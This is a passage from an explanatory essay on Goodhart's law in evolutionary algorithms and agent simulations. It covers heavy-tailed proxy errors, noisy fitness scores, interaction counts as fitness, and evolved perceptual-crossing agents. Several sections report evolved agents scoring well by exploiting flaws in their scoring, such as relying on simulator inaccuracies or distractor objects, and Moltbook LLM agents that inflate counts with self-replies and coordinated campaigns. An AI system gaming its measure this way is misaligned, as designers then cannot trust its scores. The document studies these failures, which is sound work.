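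A genetic algorithm usually starts with a random population that is poor in every respect, so selecting on almost any proxy will improve it. A designer who only compares the champion with the first generation may conclude that the proxy works, when a better fitness function would have found a far better agent.

### When a few errors are huge

How selection affects the goal depends a lot on how common very large errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and assume at first that the goal and error are independent. They then select the candidates whose measure exceeds a threshold and calculate how the goal changes as the threshold rises.

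If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the average goal value of the selected candidates keeps rising as selection gets stronger. The correlation between goal and measure among those candidates shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If the goal is limited to values between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common, the average rises and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection is useless but harmless.

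The strong version occurs when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. If the errors follow a power law, the average goal value rises at first as selection strengthens, then falls back to the average of a population with no selection.

For example, suppose that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks in proportion to x^−2.5. If the bar is 5, a perfect candidate, with a goal value of 1, needs an error of at least 4 to clear it, while a worthless candidate, with a value of 0, needs at least 5. The perfect candidate is therefore about 1.75 times as likely to succeed. If the bar is 50, the two need errors of at least 49 and 50, and the perfect candidate's advantage is only about 5 per cent. Candidates that clear this higher bar do so almost entirely because of their errors and are nearly a random sample in every other respect.

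Among candidates that clear the bar, the worse ones tend to score higher. Worse candidates need larger errors to clear it, and an error from a heavy-tailed distribution usually exceeds the minimum needed by an amount proportional to that minimum. With the bar at 5, worthless candidates that clear it score about 8.3 on average, and perfect ones about 7.7. A candidate with a very high score therefore tends to be worse than one with a moderately high score.

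How well a proxy works under strong selection depends on how the tail of its errors compares with the tail of the goal. If outstanding candidates are more common than extreme errors, the proxy works very well among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the errors are not independent of the goal. When the errors have their heaviest tails among the worst candidates, harder selection can make the average goal value worse without limit, even though the errors average zero at every value of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi later developed a general treatment that does not assume independence.

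A high correlation between goal and measure gives little protection when the tails are heavy. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, it is safe to keep no fewer than the top 49 per cent of candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and no fewer than the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent takes a correlation of 0.99995. In the worked example with normal distributions, a correlation of 0.8 was enough to keep only the top 10 per cent, or even the top 1 per cent, but the correlation alone does not show whether the distributions are normal or heavy-tailed.

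El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how much a user's tastes would shift towards whatever the algorithm showed. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, while the setting with the highest measure scored 986. They caution that an example this simple is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that the setting with the highest measure can do very badly on the goal even when the two are strongly correlated.

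Heavy-tailed errors are probably fairly common in evolutionary search, because bugs can raise a score disproportionately, as the one in Q\*bert did. The theorems apply to candidates drawn from a fixed distribution, but a genetic algorithm breeds new candidates from the highest scorers. Breeding this way is likely to worsen the problem if offspring inherit the error, because the descendants of a single candidate with a large error can then take over the population.

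### Selection of the luckiest

Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, found that luck can slow evolution over the long run if selection is too strong, even though offspring do not inherit luck.

In the model, K parents produce N children in total, and each parent has the same number. A child's genotype is a single number, equal to its parent's genotype plus a random mutation. Its phenotype is its genotype plus a random amount that represents luck. The K children with the highest phenotypes become the next parents, but they pass on only their genotypes. The genotype represents the goal, and the phenotype represents the proxy. The procedure closely resembles an evolution strategy that replaces all the parents in every generation.

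Choosing fewer parents makes selection stronger. In simulations with 100,000 individuals, this sped up adaptation until a critical point, beyond which it slowed adaptation down. That point depends on how large the luck is relative to the mutations. If luck is smaller, there is no such point, and it is best to breed from a handful of individuals however large the population. If luck is twice as large as the mutations, the theoretical best number of parents is the cube root of the population size, or about 46 in 100,000. If it is three times as large, the best number is the square root, or about 316. These numbers are rough because the formula describes the limit of very large populations, and real populations approach that limit slowly as they grow.

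Under moderate selection, the best genotypes are good enough to put children above the phenotype threshold with ordinary luck. Under very strong selection, the threshold is higher than even the best genotype, so no child survives without exceptional luck. The few children with outstanding genotypes are unlikely to be that lucky. Many more children have merely good genotypes, and some of them will be lucky enough to survive. The population therefore loses its best genotypes in every generation.

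The population also loses diversity. When luck dominates and is three times as large as the mutations, two random individuals typically share an ancestor only about three generations back, regardless of population size. With moderate selection, that time increases slowly with population size.

Talyigás and colleagues call this an instance of Goodhart's law, but it is milder than the heavy-tailed case because the population still improves, only more slowly than it could. The slowdown is also hard to spot, because it appears over many generations and not in the short-term response to selection. They found the same pattern whether luck followed a normal or a heavier-tailed distribution, and with or without sexual reproduction. It is less clear how much this matters for a typical genetic algorithm, because its population of a few hundred is far smaller than the 100,000 in their main simulations.

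### Should an algorithm ignore noise?

The usual remedy for luck is to evaluate candidates again, so that a lucky score does not keep affecting selection. Most mathematical work on noisy evolutionary search has assumed that the algorithm rescores candidates whenever it compares them.

Antipov and Doerr found little rigorous support for rescoring beyond two analyses of ant-colony optimisation, a search method that imitates the trails of foraging ants. When path lengths varied at random, the algorithm essentially failed to find the shortest path without rescoring but performed well with it. Rescoring takes extra computing time, and the user has to know in advance that the scores are noisy.

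Their own result, for an algorithm with a single parent, favours keeping the parent's first score. The task scores a string of bits by the number of consecutive ones at its start, and noise can flip bits just before evaluation. For example, the string 11101110 has a true score of 3. If noise flips the fourth bit, the evaluator receives 11111110 and records a 7. The algorithm then keeps this inflated score for the parent and rejects any child that scores less than 7. But once a mutation flips that same fourth bit, the child's true score is 7, so the algorithm can accept it and continue the search from an accurate score.

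Rescoring removes this mistake but introduces another, because a good parent sometimes looks worse than it is when the algorithm scores it again, and a worse child can then replace it. Near the optimum, most mutations are harmful, so many children are worse than their parent and could replace it in this way.

Experiments agree with the proof. Antipov and Doerr ran each version 128 times per setting, on strings of up to 512 bits. At the highest noise level, where the noise flips one bit per evaluation on average, the version without rescoring found the optimum within the time limit in every run but one, which took about 1.4 times the limit. The version with rescoring averaged less than a tenth of the maximum score on the longest strings. It also needs twice as many evaluations per step.

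Part of this gap is due to having a single parent. A larger population gives a good candidate more than one chance to survive, and *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) links population size to robustness against noise. Rescoring may therefore do less harm, and perhaps also help less, in an algorithm with hundreds of candidates.

The two sides are also concerned with different errors. Rescoring, averaging several runs, and taking the lowest of four, as EvoFlock does, all address errors that vary from one evaluation to the next, such as those caused by the chance movements of simulated ants. Antipov and Doerr's argument also requires that some nearby candidate can truly earn the false score. This is always possible in their task, because a noisy score is always the true score of a similar string. But if a simulator occasionally glitches and returns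 a score that no candidate can earn, an algorithm that stores that score and replaces a parent only with a candidate that scores at least as well could be stuck permanently.

Neither rescoring candidates nor ignoring noise helps when the error comes from the candidate itself. One of Krcah's towers is just as tall on its hundredth evaluation as on its first, so rescoring doesn't change its score, and the tower still wins if the algorithm ignores noise. Even if ignoring noise improves the search, the champion's recorded score may still include luck, so a designer who wants to know how good the champion is has to test it again.

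### When does a proxy hold?

Many proxies still work well enough. John and colleagues call any divergence between a proxy and its goal, even a partial one, "proxy failure", and they look for what cases in economics, biology and machine learning have in common. Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats were soon running around the city, and some people bred rats for the reward.

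"Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails" argues that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy always creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, but that it diverges only if nothing in the system constrains or counterbalances that pressure. The agent must also have more than one way to produce the proxy, a condition the paper includes in its definition of an agent. When Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, there were at least three ways to obtain a tail, and only one of them reduced the number of rats.

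This explains much of what happened in EvoFlock. Boids with no target speed could keep their spacing by staying still, while fast ones mostly had to fly in parallel to keep theirs. Once Reynolds added a speed objective, the spacing score worked as a proxy for flocking, even though its formula had not changed. Whether a proxy works therefore depends partly on the agents and their environment.

A proxy can still serve the goal even if agents pursue only the proxy. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) represents the proxy and the goal as two directions in a space of possible practices. The cosine of the angle between them measures how much reliable information the proxy carries about the goal. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, and practices aimed entirely at the proxy still produce half as much of the goal as practices aimed at the goal itself.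 At 90 degrees they contribute nothing, and beyond that they do harm. Braganza suspects that the angle drifts towards 90 degrees as a system becomes more complex, because there are more ways for the proxy to fail.

In Braganza's model, people compete on a measure, as scientists do on publications, and corruption settles at a stable level that depends on this angle and on how much people want to do their jobs well for its own sake. Candidates in a genetic algorithm have no such motivation, so the designer has to supply the missing restraint and can do so by adding objectives, changing the environment or throwing out a bad run. Most of the repairs by Sims, Krcah and Ofria were of this kind, and each researcher had to notice that something was wrong before making them.

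Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2024), in a commentary on John and colleagues, argue that a diverse and changing pool of agents mitigates proxy failure. In a genetic algorithm, diversity could either reduce the problem or make it worse. Copies of one flawed winner take over a varied population more slowly, which gives better candidates time to catch up. But a varied population also tries more kinds of solution, and some of those may exploit a flaw that a narrower search would miss.

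## What does a count of interactions leave out?

An interaction count used as a fitness score gives equal weight to every contact, message or click. Researchers have rewarded simulated agents each time they cross paths, and social media companies track engagement with similar counts. The count leaves out how long a contact lasts, what passes between the two parties, who they are and whether both wanted it. It also leaves out the agents that get no contact and whatever happens afterwards. Each omission lets some behaviour raise the score without improving the social outcome.

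### Six omissions

Moltbook, a social network whose participants are all AI agents, shows how large a count of interactions can grow when little else is happening. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026. The agents are programs built on language models, and every 30 minutes they fetch a checklist from the site and work through it. Nobody selected them for the number of comments they wrote, so Moltbook is evidence about what a count can include, but not about what selection on a count would produce.

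An agent can often raise its count by keeping each contact short. In 85.6 per cent of the Moltbook threads that had any comments, no comment got a reply. A hundred unanswered comments add as much to the count as a conversation with a hundred turns. *Nudging Cooperation in a Crowd Experiment* reports on a thumb-wrestling game in which players tried to win as many rounds as they could. Pairs who agreed on the winner finished a round in about 2.6 seconds, while real contests took about 15. At that rate, a pair could finish 23 agreed rounds in a minute but only four real ones, so a designer who wanted lively contests would select for staged contests by counting rounds.

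A count of interactions also leaves out whether a comment engages with the post it replies to. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared comments with posts using a classifier trained on human debates and online conversations. It classified 64.6 per cent of the comments as neither supporting, disputing nor rephrasing the post. Some of these comments may still be worth having, since a joke or a thank-you would fall into the same group. But half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and one post drew at least 25,786 comments and only two upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the gap between comments and upvotes to the checklist, which included a step for commenting but none for upvoting.

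If a count ignores who the partner is, an agent can raise it by talking to itself or to copies of itself. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 8.0 per cent of replies on Moltbook came from agents answering their own content, and that nearly one agent in seven belonged to a coordinated campaign. Contact was also mostly one-way. Only 3.3 per cent of the pairs that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) treats reciprocity, repeated exchange and lasting conversation as signs of social behaviour. By that standard, even a large crowd of agents reacting separately to one popular post is not very social.

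*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that mutual links and connected groups of three were rarer among the agents than expected from how active each agent was. The total number of interactions would not have revealed this, because it grew with the size of the network much as it does among people.

A count of interactions leaves out who meets whom, which matters even when all the partners are real and distinct. In *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread*, Wijayatilake, Bansal and colleagues (2026) used 580 real animal networks to simulate the spread of a disease that could pass on at any contact and a behaviour that animals tended to adopt once most of their contacts had it. They adjusted the two to spread equally fast on random networks of the same size and density. On real networks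 with many small, separate groups, the disease took longer to reach three-quarters of the animals, while the behaviour took less time. The effect was modest, since network structure and the type of contagion together explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in spreading time. Still, two populations with the same number of contacts can differ in how much useful behaviour and how much disease they spread.

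A count also rises when one side doesn't want the contact. An agent that chases another around an arena can score again each time it catches up, so the other agent's attempts to escape may even raise the chaser's score. A less obvious case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. Broom and Křivan (2020) describe a repeated version in which players may leave their partner after any round. Pairs that include a defector break up after one round, while two cooperators stay together as long as they can. *Evolutionary game theory with time constraints* reports that cooperation evolves under this rule when payoffs determine success.

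Counting meetings would probably reverse that result. If new partners are always available, a defector can have 20 meetings in 20 rounds because each partner leaves, while a cooperator who finds another cooperator straight away has only one. Selection would then favour the defector.

A count of interactions doesn't show how they are distributed, and some agents may get none. Moltbook posts received about five comments each on average, but 59.6 per cent received none. If fitness is the total number of comments, another comment on the most popular post raises it as much as the first comment on an ignored one. A count also leaves out what the interactions do to the population. *On The Structure of Competitive Societies*, by Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, uses a simple model to show that the same number of meetings can have very different effects. Whenever two agents meet, one of them gains a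 point of social standing, and agents also lose points over time. Suppose they lose points at 60 per cent of the average rate at which they gain them. If the agent with the higher standing wins the point nine times in ten, a quarter of the population stays at the bottom while the rest keep rising. If the agent with the lower standing wins more often than not, everyone rises together.

Finally, agents may interact without influencing one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared what Moltbook agents posted before and after they commented on another agent's post. On average, their later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than their earlier ones. The results looked much the same when the researchers substituted a random post from the same day. The agents didn't move towards the style or subjects of their own best-rated posts either.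 The paper calls this "interaction without influence". The test is narrow because it covers only the agents' posts over a short period, but a designer who wanted agents to learn from one another would find little sign of it here, despite the very high number of interactions.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent spends a share p of each hour seeking company. Its meetings last d minutes, with one minute between them, so it has 60p/(d + 1) meetings an hour. A meeting yields no benefit for its first 4 minutes, while the two agents get acquainted, and then one unit a minute up to a maximum of 6. The designer wants to maximize benefit but uses the number of meetings as the fitness score.

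| p | d (minutes) | Meetings per hour | Minutes in company per hour | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 54 | 30 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 54.5 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 59 | 1 | 59 | 6 |

At first, the agent has 1.2 nine-minute meetings an hour, each worth 5 units, for a benefit of 6 units an hour. Selection then raises p to 1, which gives 6 meetings an hour and a benefit of 30. Up to this point the count is a perfect proxy for benefit, because every meeting is worth the same.

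Once the agent spends the whole hour seeking company, it can raise the count further only by shortening its meetings. With five-minute meetings it has 10 an hour, but the benefit falls to 10. With one-minute meetings it has 30 an hour, and the benefit is zero. In the Price equation, the covariance between count and benefit is positive while agents differ in p, and becomes negative when they differ only in meeting length.

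This path assumes that p changes first. If the meetings get shorter first, the benefit falls from the beginning. With p still at 0.2, cutting them from nine minutes to five lowers the benefit from 6 to 2. A genetic algorithm would normally change both settings during the same run, so the benefit might rise only a little before it falls. An agent that begins with 59-minute meetings, however, gains on both measures by shortening them, until they last ten minutes.

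Scoring the total minutes in company instead of the number of meetings causes the opposite problem, because it favours agents that stay in a meeting long after it has stopped being useful. Selection lengthens the one-minute meetings, and the benefit rises with the score until d reaches 10 minutes, the best length. The score keeps rising after that because longer meetings mean fewer one-minute gaps. At d = 59, the agent has one meeting an hour and a benefit of 6. Between d = 10 and d = 59, the score rises by 8 per cent while the benefit falls by more than 80 per cent.

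### When contact affects everyone else

In the constructed example, a meeting affects only the agents that take part. Real contact can also spread benefits and harms through a whole population, so the best amount of contact for the group may differ from the amount that evolution favours. Cooney, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Social dilemmas of sociality due to beneficial and costly contagion*, study this with a model of natural selection or imitation, not a genetic algorithm.

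In the model, contact spreads a good contagion, such as useful information, and a bad one, such as a disease. Individuals can catch either, lose it after a while and catch it again. The interaction rate sets R, the number of others one carrier would pass the good contagion to if nobody else had it. The corresponding number for the bad contagion is cR, so c measures how readily the bad contagion spreads compared with the good one. A contagion dies out if its number is 1 or less. Otherwise, the share of the population carrying it settles at 1 − 1/R for the good contagion and 1 − 1/(cR) for the bad one.

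An individual's welfare is G^α × H^(1−α), where G is the share of time it has the good contagion and H is the share of time it is free of the bad one. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is higher if the good contagion matters more. If everyone shares the same interaction rate, the one that gives them the highest welfare is

R_best = max(1/c, 1/(1 − α))

Evolution instead settles on a rate at which no individual can do better than the others by interacting slightly more or less:

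R_evolved = max(1, 1/c + α/(1 − α))

The two rates are equal only when c = 1. Evolution produces too much contact if the good contagion spreads more easily than the bad one, and too little if it spreads less easily.

For example, let α be 0.75 and c be 0.25. The best rate is 4, at which 75 per cent of the population has the information and the disease cannot spread. But when nobody is ill, an individual that mixes more than the others gains information at no risk, so selection favours more mixing. The evolved rate is 7, at which 86 per cent have the information but 43 per cent have the disease, and welfare falls from 0.81 to 0.77.

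If α is 0.25 and c is 4, the best rate is 1.33 and the evolved rate is 1. Individuals cut their contacts to avoid the disease without accounting for the information they would have helped to pass on. The information dies out, but 75 per cent of the population still has the disease, and welfare drops to zero, the lowest possible value.

Selection in this model acts on each individual's welfare, which is a much better score than a count, but it still does not produce the best rate. Selection on the number of contacts would keep increasing R. In the first example, at R = 40, nearly everyone has the information, 90 per cent have the disease, and welfare is 0.55.

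Cooney and colleagues find the same kind of mismatch for a wide range of welfare functions. They also find that it shrinks when individuals mix mainly with others who have the same interaction rate, because those who mix too much then bear more of the consequences themselves. In the main version of their deliberately simple model, individuals meet at random and the two contagions do not affect each other.

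### Conditions under which a count works

If a designer wants interactions for their own sake, the count is the goal and not a proxy for it. Otherwise, the total benefit is the number of interactions times their average benefit. When the number doubles, the total rises only if the average stays above half its former value. In the constructed example, cutting meetings from nine minutes to five produced 1.67 times as many meetings, but each was worth a fifth as much, so the total benefit fell to about a third of what it had been.

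A count of interactions is a fair proxy when the interactions are uniform and the search can't change what each one is worth. If the rules fix every meeting at nine minutes, the agent can only raise its count by spending more time seeking company, which is what the designer wants. Evolutionary game theory often assumes equal length too, but Křivan and Cressman's *Interaction times change evolutionary outcomes* shows that dropping this assumption can change the result. In the Hawk-Dove game, aggressive Hawks and peaceful Doves compete for a resource. The standard prediction is that only Hawks survive if fighting does little harm, but both can persist if fights between Hawks last long enough.

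When contacts vary, a designer may be able to score something better than their number. *Modeling framework unifying contact and social networks* (2023), for example, uses a genetic algorithm to tune a model of human contact, scoring the model by how closely its contact patterns resemble recorded ones.

Contacts should also be hard to fake. On Moltbook they took almost no effort, and one agent produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. A wheeled robot that has to cross an arena to reach a partner can't make contacts that quickly. Every contact has to take effort, however, because two robots that have already met could otherwise stay side by side and keep bumping into each other.

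A count also works better when contact is scarce, since an agent that rarely meets anyone usually has worthwhile meetings still to gain. In the first contagion example, any increase in the interaction rate between 1 and 4 improves welfare. But Cooney and colleagues find that if welfare is a weighted sum of G and H, more contact is always better for some values of α and c. In most other cases, selection on the count gradually removes the scarcity that made it a good proxy, so a count that works well in the first generations can fail later in the same run.

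## What evolved when agents were rewarded for crossing each other?

In a few experiments, researchers have evolved pairs of agents using a fitness function that counts how often the two pass each other. The agents perform the perceptual crossing task, a computer version of a psychology experiment on how people recognise each other through touch. Each agent has one or a few sensors and a small neural network, so researchers can work out what evolved and why it scored well.

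### The task

Two agents move in either direction around a ring 600 units long and can pass through anything they meet. Each has a contact sensor that gives the same signal whatever it touches. An agent can meet its partner, a fixed object, or the partner's "shadow", which copies the partner's movements at a set distance. The partner also senses the contact when the agent touches it, but senses nothing and can't respond when the agent touches its shadow. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares the first case to two people looking each other in the eye, and the second to looking at someone who is looking away.

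In the original experiment, by Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, blindfolded people moved a cursor and felt a touch on one finger at each contact. They clicked when they thought they had met the other person, and were right about 70 per cent of the time. Yet they were as likely to click after a contact with the shadow as after a contact with the person.

Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007) explain in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?* how both results can be true. Someone who touches the shadow turns back towards it, but the other person is still searching and soon moves away, and the shadow moves with them. When two people touch each other, both turn back, so they keep meeting and touch each other far more often than they touch shadows. Most of their clicks are therefore correct, even though they can't tell a person from a shadow. Repeated crossing is a good sign that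 a pair has met, so it is natural to count crossings.

### Agents that stopped at everything

Di Paolo and colleagues first rewarded agents for being close to each other instead. Fitness was 1 minus the average distance between the agents, measured as a fraction of the maximum possible distance of 300 units. Both agents in a trial had the same network, so each candidate met a copy of itself. The goal was for the agents to find each other and stay together without getting stuck at the fixed object or the shadow.

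The first runs produced agents that stopped at whatever they touched. In most of the possible cases, the two agents met each other first, or one ran into the other after it had stopped, and they stayed together and got a perfect score. In the remaining cases, they never met because at least one had stopped at something other than its partner. The average score was respectable for agents that treated a partner and a fixed object alike. It was probably hard to improve through small mutations, since an agent that starts moving away from fixed objects is likely to leave its partner too.

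The researchers then added a delay of 50 time steps between a contact and the signal reaching the network. By the time an agent reacted, it had already passed the object and had to turn back, then overshot again. With the delay, pairs of agents evolved to sweep back and forth across each other, much as some of the human subjects did.

This movement also let the agents distinguish a partner from a fixed object. Two agents moving at the same speed in opposite directions pass each other in half the time either takes to pass a stationary object. The evolved agents stayed after short contacts and moved on after long ones. When the researchers made the fixed object smaller, the agents often stayed with it as if it were the partner.

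The agents evolved to leave the shadow quickly, even though it moves exactly as the partner does, while leaving the fixed object took longer to evolve. An agent has to move away from a fixed object, whereas a shadow moves away by itself. The human data fit this pattern, with about 33 per cent of contacts at the fixed object and 15 per cent at the shadow.

The delay made stopping on contact impractical, and closeness then became a better proxy, although the goal and the fitness function stayed the same. Spacing similarly became a better proxy in EvoFlock once the boids had to keep moving.

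### A count with a ceiling

The second model in the same paper counts crossings directly. Di Paolo and colleagues removed the fixed object and the shadow, put walls at the ends of the track and gave each agent six sensors. They evolved two populations of 20, called top and bottom agents, and tested every top agent with every bottom agent. A top agent's fitness was its average number of crossings. A bottom agent also met a recording of its partner's movements, which could not respond to it. Its score with each partner was

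crossings with the live partner × (20 − crossings with the recording)

and its fitness was the average over all 20 partners. Each count stopped at 20, a limit that the researchers set "to avoid unreasonable oscillation". An agent that crosses everything 20 times scores 20 × 0 = 0, while one with 20 live crossings and 5 recorded ones scores 300 out of a possible 400.

The bottom agents evolved to stay with a live partner and drift away from a recording, without any special mechanism for detecting a response. In a live trial, the bottom agent moves a little way from the wall, the top agent catches it, and their interaction brings it back. A recording can't adjust, so a slight difference in timing permanently separates the agent from it. Sensor noise also separated agents from recordings, but live pairs corrected for it.

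The count worked here, but it was used with the ceiling, which removed any reward for crossing as fast as possible, and the penalty, which did the same for crossing indiscriminately. Di Paolo and colleagues don't report a run without them, so we can't tell how badly the count would have done alone.

### Adding crossings to closeness

In 2022, Izquierdo, Severino and Merritt evolved successful agents without the delay, which researchers had thought for years was necessary. Sangati and Fukushima (2023), in *PCE simulation toolkit*, confirmed that result with their own program, the first for this task with published code.

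Without the delay, Izquierdo and colleagues found two kinds of successful pair. Perpetual crossers keep passing back and forth over each other. Minimal crossers pass each other a few times, then stop crossing and stay close together. Both score well on closeness. Earlier papers had described only perpetual crossers, but most had reported a single solution, so minimal crossers may have evolved before without being reported. The researchers assumed that perpetual crossing was preferable because the agents never stop interacting, so they added a reward for the number of crossings to get more of it.

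Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023), in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, used the same kind of reward in a larger experiment. Their candidates were networks of two, three or four neurons, and each again met a copy of itself. The basic score for a trial was

f = 1 − (d̄ − 2) / 298

where d̄ is the average distance between the agents during the second half of the trial. The first half didn't count, which gave them time to find each other. If a candidate's average score was above 0.99, it received extra points in proportion to its number of crossings. Otherwise, its crossings earned nothing.

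This gate is strict. A score of 0.99 means an average distance of about 5 units, on a ring where the agents can be 300 apart. Each candidate had 234 trials, and a pair that ignores each other scores about 0.5 in a trial, so five such failures would keep an otherwise perfect candidate below the gate.

Without a gate, a plain count of crossings would rank two agents that ignore each other above a pair of minimal crossers that has already met and settled down. Agents circle the ring in opposite directions when they sense nothing, and their top speed is 2 units of distance per unit of time. Two agents that ignore every contact and circle at nearly full speed therefore cross about every 150 units of time, or two or three times in the 400 units that count. The settled pair doesn't cross at all in that period. With the gate, the crossings of the pair that ignores each other are worth nothing because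 its closeness score is only about 0.5.

### What the champions did

Merritt and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm 100 times for each network size, with 96 candidates and 1,000 generations per run. Of the 300 champions, 34 had a fitness above 0.99.

They then retested all 300 on closeness alone, with 36,000 starting positions instead of 78, trials twice as long and a time step one-fifth as long. Only 26 scored above 0.99 this time, and the researchers called these robust. The shorter time step was a useful check because, in preliminary work, most agents that evolved with a coarse step failed when the simulation used a finer one. Like Karl Sims's twitching swimmers, those agents apparently depended on the simulator's inaccuracies.

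Merritt and colleagues separated the two kinds of crosser by looking at the last 100 units of time in each trial. They classed a network as a perpetual crosser if its agents still crossed during that time, and as a minimal crosser if the agents stayed close without crossing.

| Neurons | Champions | Fitness above 0.99 | Robust | Perpetual crossers | Minimal crossers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
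| 3 | 100 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 100 | 19 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 300 | 34 | 26 | 8 | 18 |

The manuscript gives the number of four-neuron perpetual crossers as four in one place and five in another. The table uses five, which fits the total of 13 and the percentages the manuscript reports elsewhere.

So 18 of the 26 robust networks produced agents that stopped crossing, even though further crossings would have earned them more points. Merritt and colleagues don't explain why. One likely reason is that crossings didn't count until a population had solved nearly the whole task, and by then it may have consisted mostly of near-copies of one minimal crosser. It would be difficult to turn that agent into a perpetual crosser through small mutations if the intermediate versions lost some closeness, because a drop below 0.99 also forfeits the reward for crossing.

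The crossing count clearly didn't dominate the search, since the robust networks still kept their agents together when tested on closeness alone, and most didn't maximise crossings. It is less clear that the reward had much effect. Merritt and colleagues didn't run the same experiment without the reward, or with an ungated count, so the eight perpetual crossers might have evolved anyway.

*The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions*, by Severino, Winkler and Barwich, describes a later experiment with a fitness function based on distance alone, which is the nearest thing to a comparison. In 1,000 runs with three-neuron networks, 183 champions scored above 0.99 and 111 (11 per cent) were robust, compared with 10 per cent for three-neuron networks with the crossing reward. The reward apparently made little difference to how often evolution found a robust solution. The paper doesn't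 divide the 111 into perpetual and minimal crossers, so we can't tell from it whether the reward produced more crossing.

### Relying on the wrong objects

The 2022 experiments did have a different problem that needed fixing, which was that many successful agents used the fixed object or the shadow to find their partner. For example, an agent might touch the shadow first, and that contact would put its network into a state that made it respond correctly when it met its partner next. Merritt and colleagues say this could be seen as cheating, because these objects are meant to be distractions in a study of how agents respond to each other.

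Neither closeness nor a count of crossings can detect this, because both measure whether the agents end up together, which they did. As with the networks that learned to eat every other item, the flaw was in the trials, which always contained the same objects in the same arrangement.

Merritt and colleagues therefore tested each candidate with all the objects present, with no fixed objects, and with no shadows. Each condition had 78 starting positions, which made up the 234 trials. An agent that needs the shadow to find its partner will tend to fail when there is no shadow, and a few failures are enough to put it below the gate. Before this change, evolving an agent that did not depend on the other objects had been mostly luck. The robust networks from the new experiment also worked when the researchers moved the fixed objects or changed the distance between agent and shadow.

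Sangati and Fukushima met a similar problem. Agents that evolved with the fixed objects always in the same place failed when the objects were elsewhere, so the researchers mostly placed the objects at random in each trial. They also used each candidate's worst trial as its fitness, because an average can hide a few bad failures. These changes made the task much harder. When agents were paired with copies of themselves, only 5 of 160 runs produced a solution that still worked from new starting positions, and all five solutions had at least three neurons.

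### Unfamiliar partners

During evolution, each network was tested only with its own copy. To find out whether the agents could interact with other partners, Merritt and colleagues paired different robust networks of the same size. A score of 0.5 was about what chance would produce, and 1 meant the pair reliably found each other. The average was 0.78 for three-neuron networks and 0.84 for four-neuron ones, but these averages are a little misleading because most pairs either did well or failed. One pair scored 1 in one arrangement and 0.67 when the two swapped sides.

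How well an agent did with a copy of itself therefore predicted poorly how well it would do with a stranger. The kind of crosser didn't predict it either. Networks with similar settings did somewhat better together by some measures, but the samples were small and the link was weaker among four-neuron networks. The published abstract concludes that genetic distance does not predict performance.

Severino and colleagues kept one agent as it had evolved and made its partner move and react faster or slower. For the networks they examined, the pair could usually cope with a tenfold difference in speed. When the difference was larger, the faster agent responded to the slower one as if it were a fixed object, and the slower agent responded to the faster one as if it were a shadow.

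Sangati and Fukushima evolved partners from two separate populations, so that they differed from the start. All 40 runs succeeded, even those with a single neuron per agent, but the solution was trivial. Typically, one agent moved slowly and sped up when it touched anything, while the other moved fast and slowed down. Once they met, they travelled around the ring at almost the same speed, repeatedly drifting apart and catching up. They scored well on closeness and would probably do well on a count of crossings too, though each agent reacted in the same way to every object.

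### Decoys

The last test used a decoy that swung back and forth at a fixed rate and over a fixed distance. It had no sensor, so the agent could not affect it. Merritt and colleagues put it on an otherwise empty ring with one of their perpetual crossers, a three-neuron agent they had already studied in detail, and varied the speed and width of the swing.

The agent kept crossing the decoy at many of these settings. Oddly, it did not do so when the decoy matched the speed and width of the agent's own movements with its copy, so it was not simply responding to anything that moved as its partner did. The number of crossings also changed abruptly between neighbouring settings. These results come from only one agent, and Merritt and colleagues leave open whether the others would behave the same way.

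The agent's normal behaviour suggests why a decoy can work. When the agent touches something, it slows down, turns back and passes over it again. In one typical trial, it did this three times at the fixed object before moving on, and it left the shadow sooner. With its partner, the crossing continued because the partner kept turning back too. During evolution, only a partner would keep moving back and forth in the same place, so an agent could succeed without distinguishing a partner that responds from an object that only moves back and forth, and a crossing count doesn't show the difference either.

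## What happens when the interactions counted are people's?

People usually have a reason for what they click on or reply to, so a designer can learn something about what they want by counting their actions. But the count is easy to misread, because people also reply to posts they hate and watch videos they later wish they had skipped.

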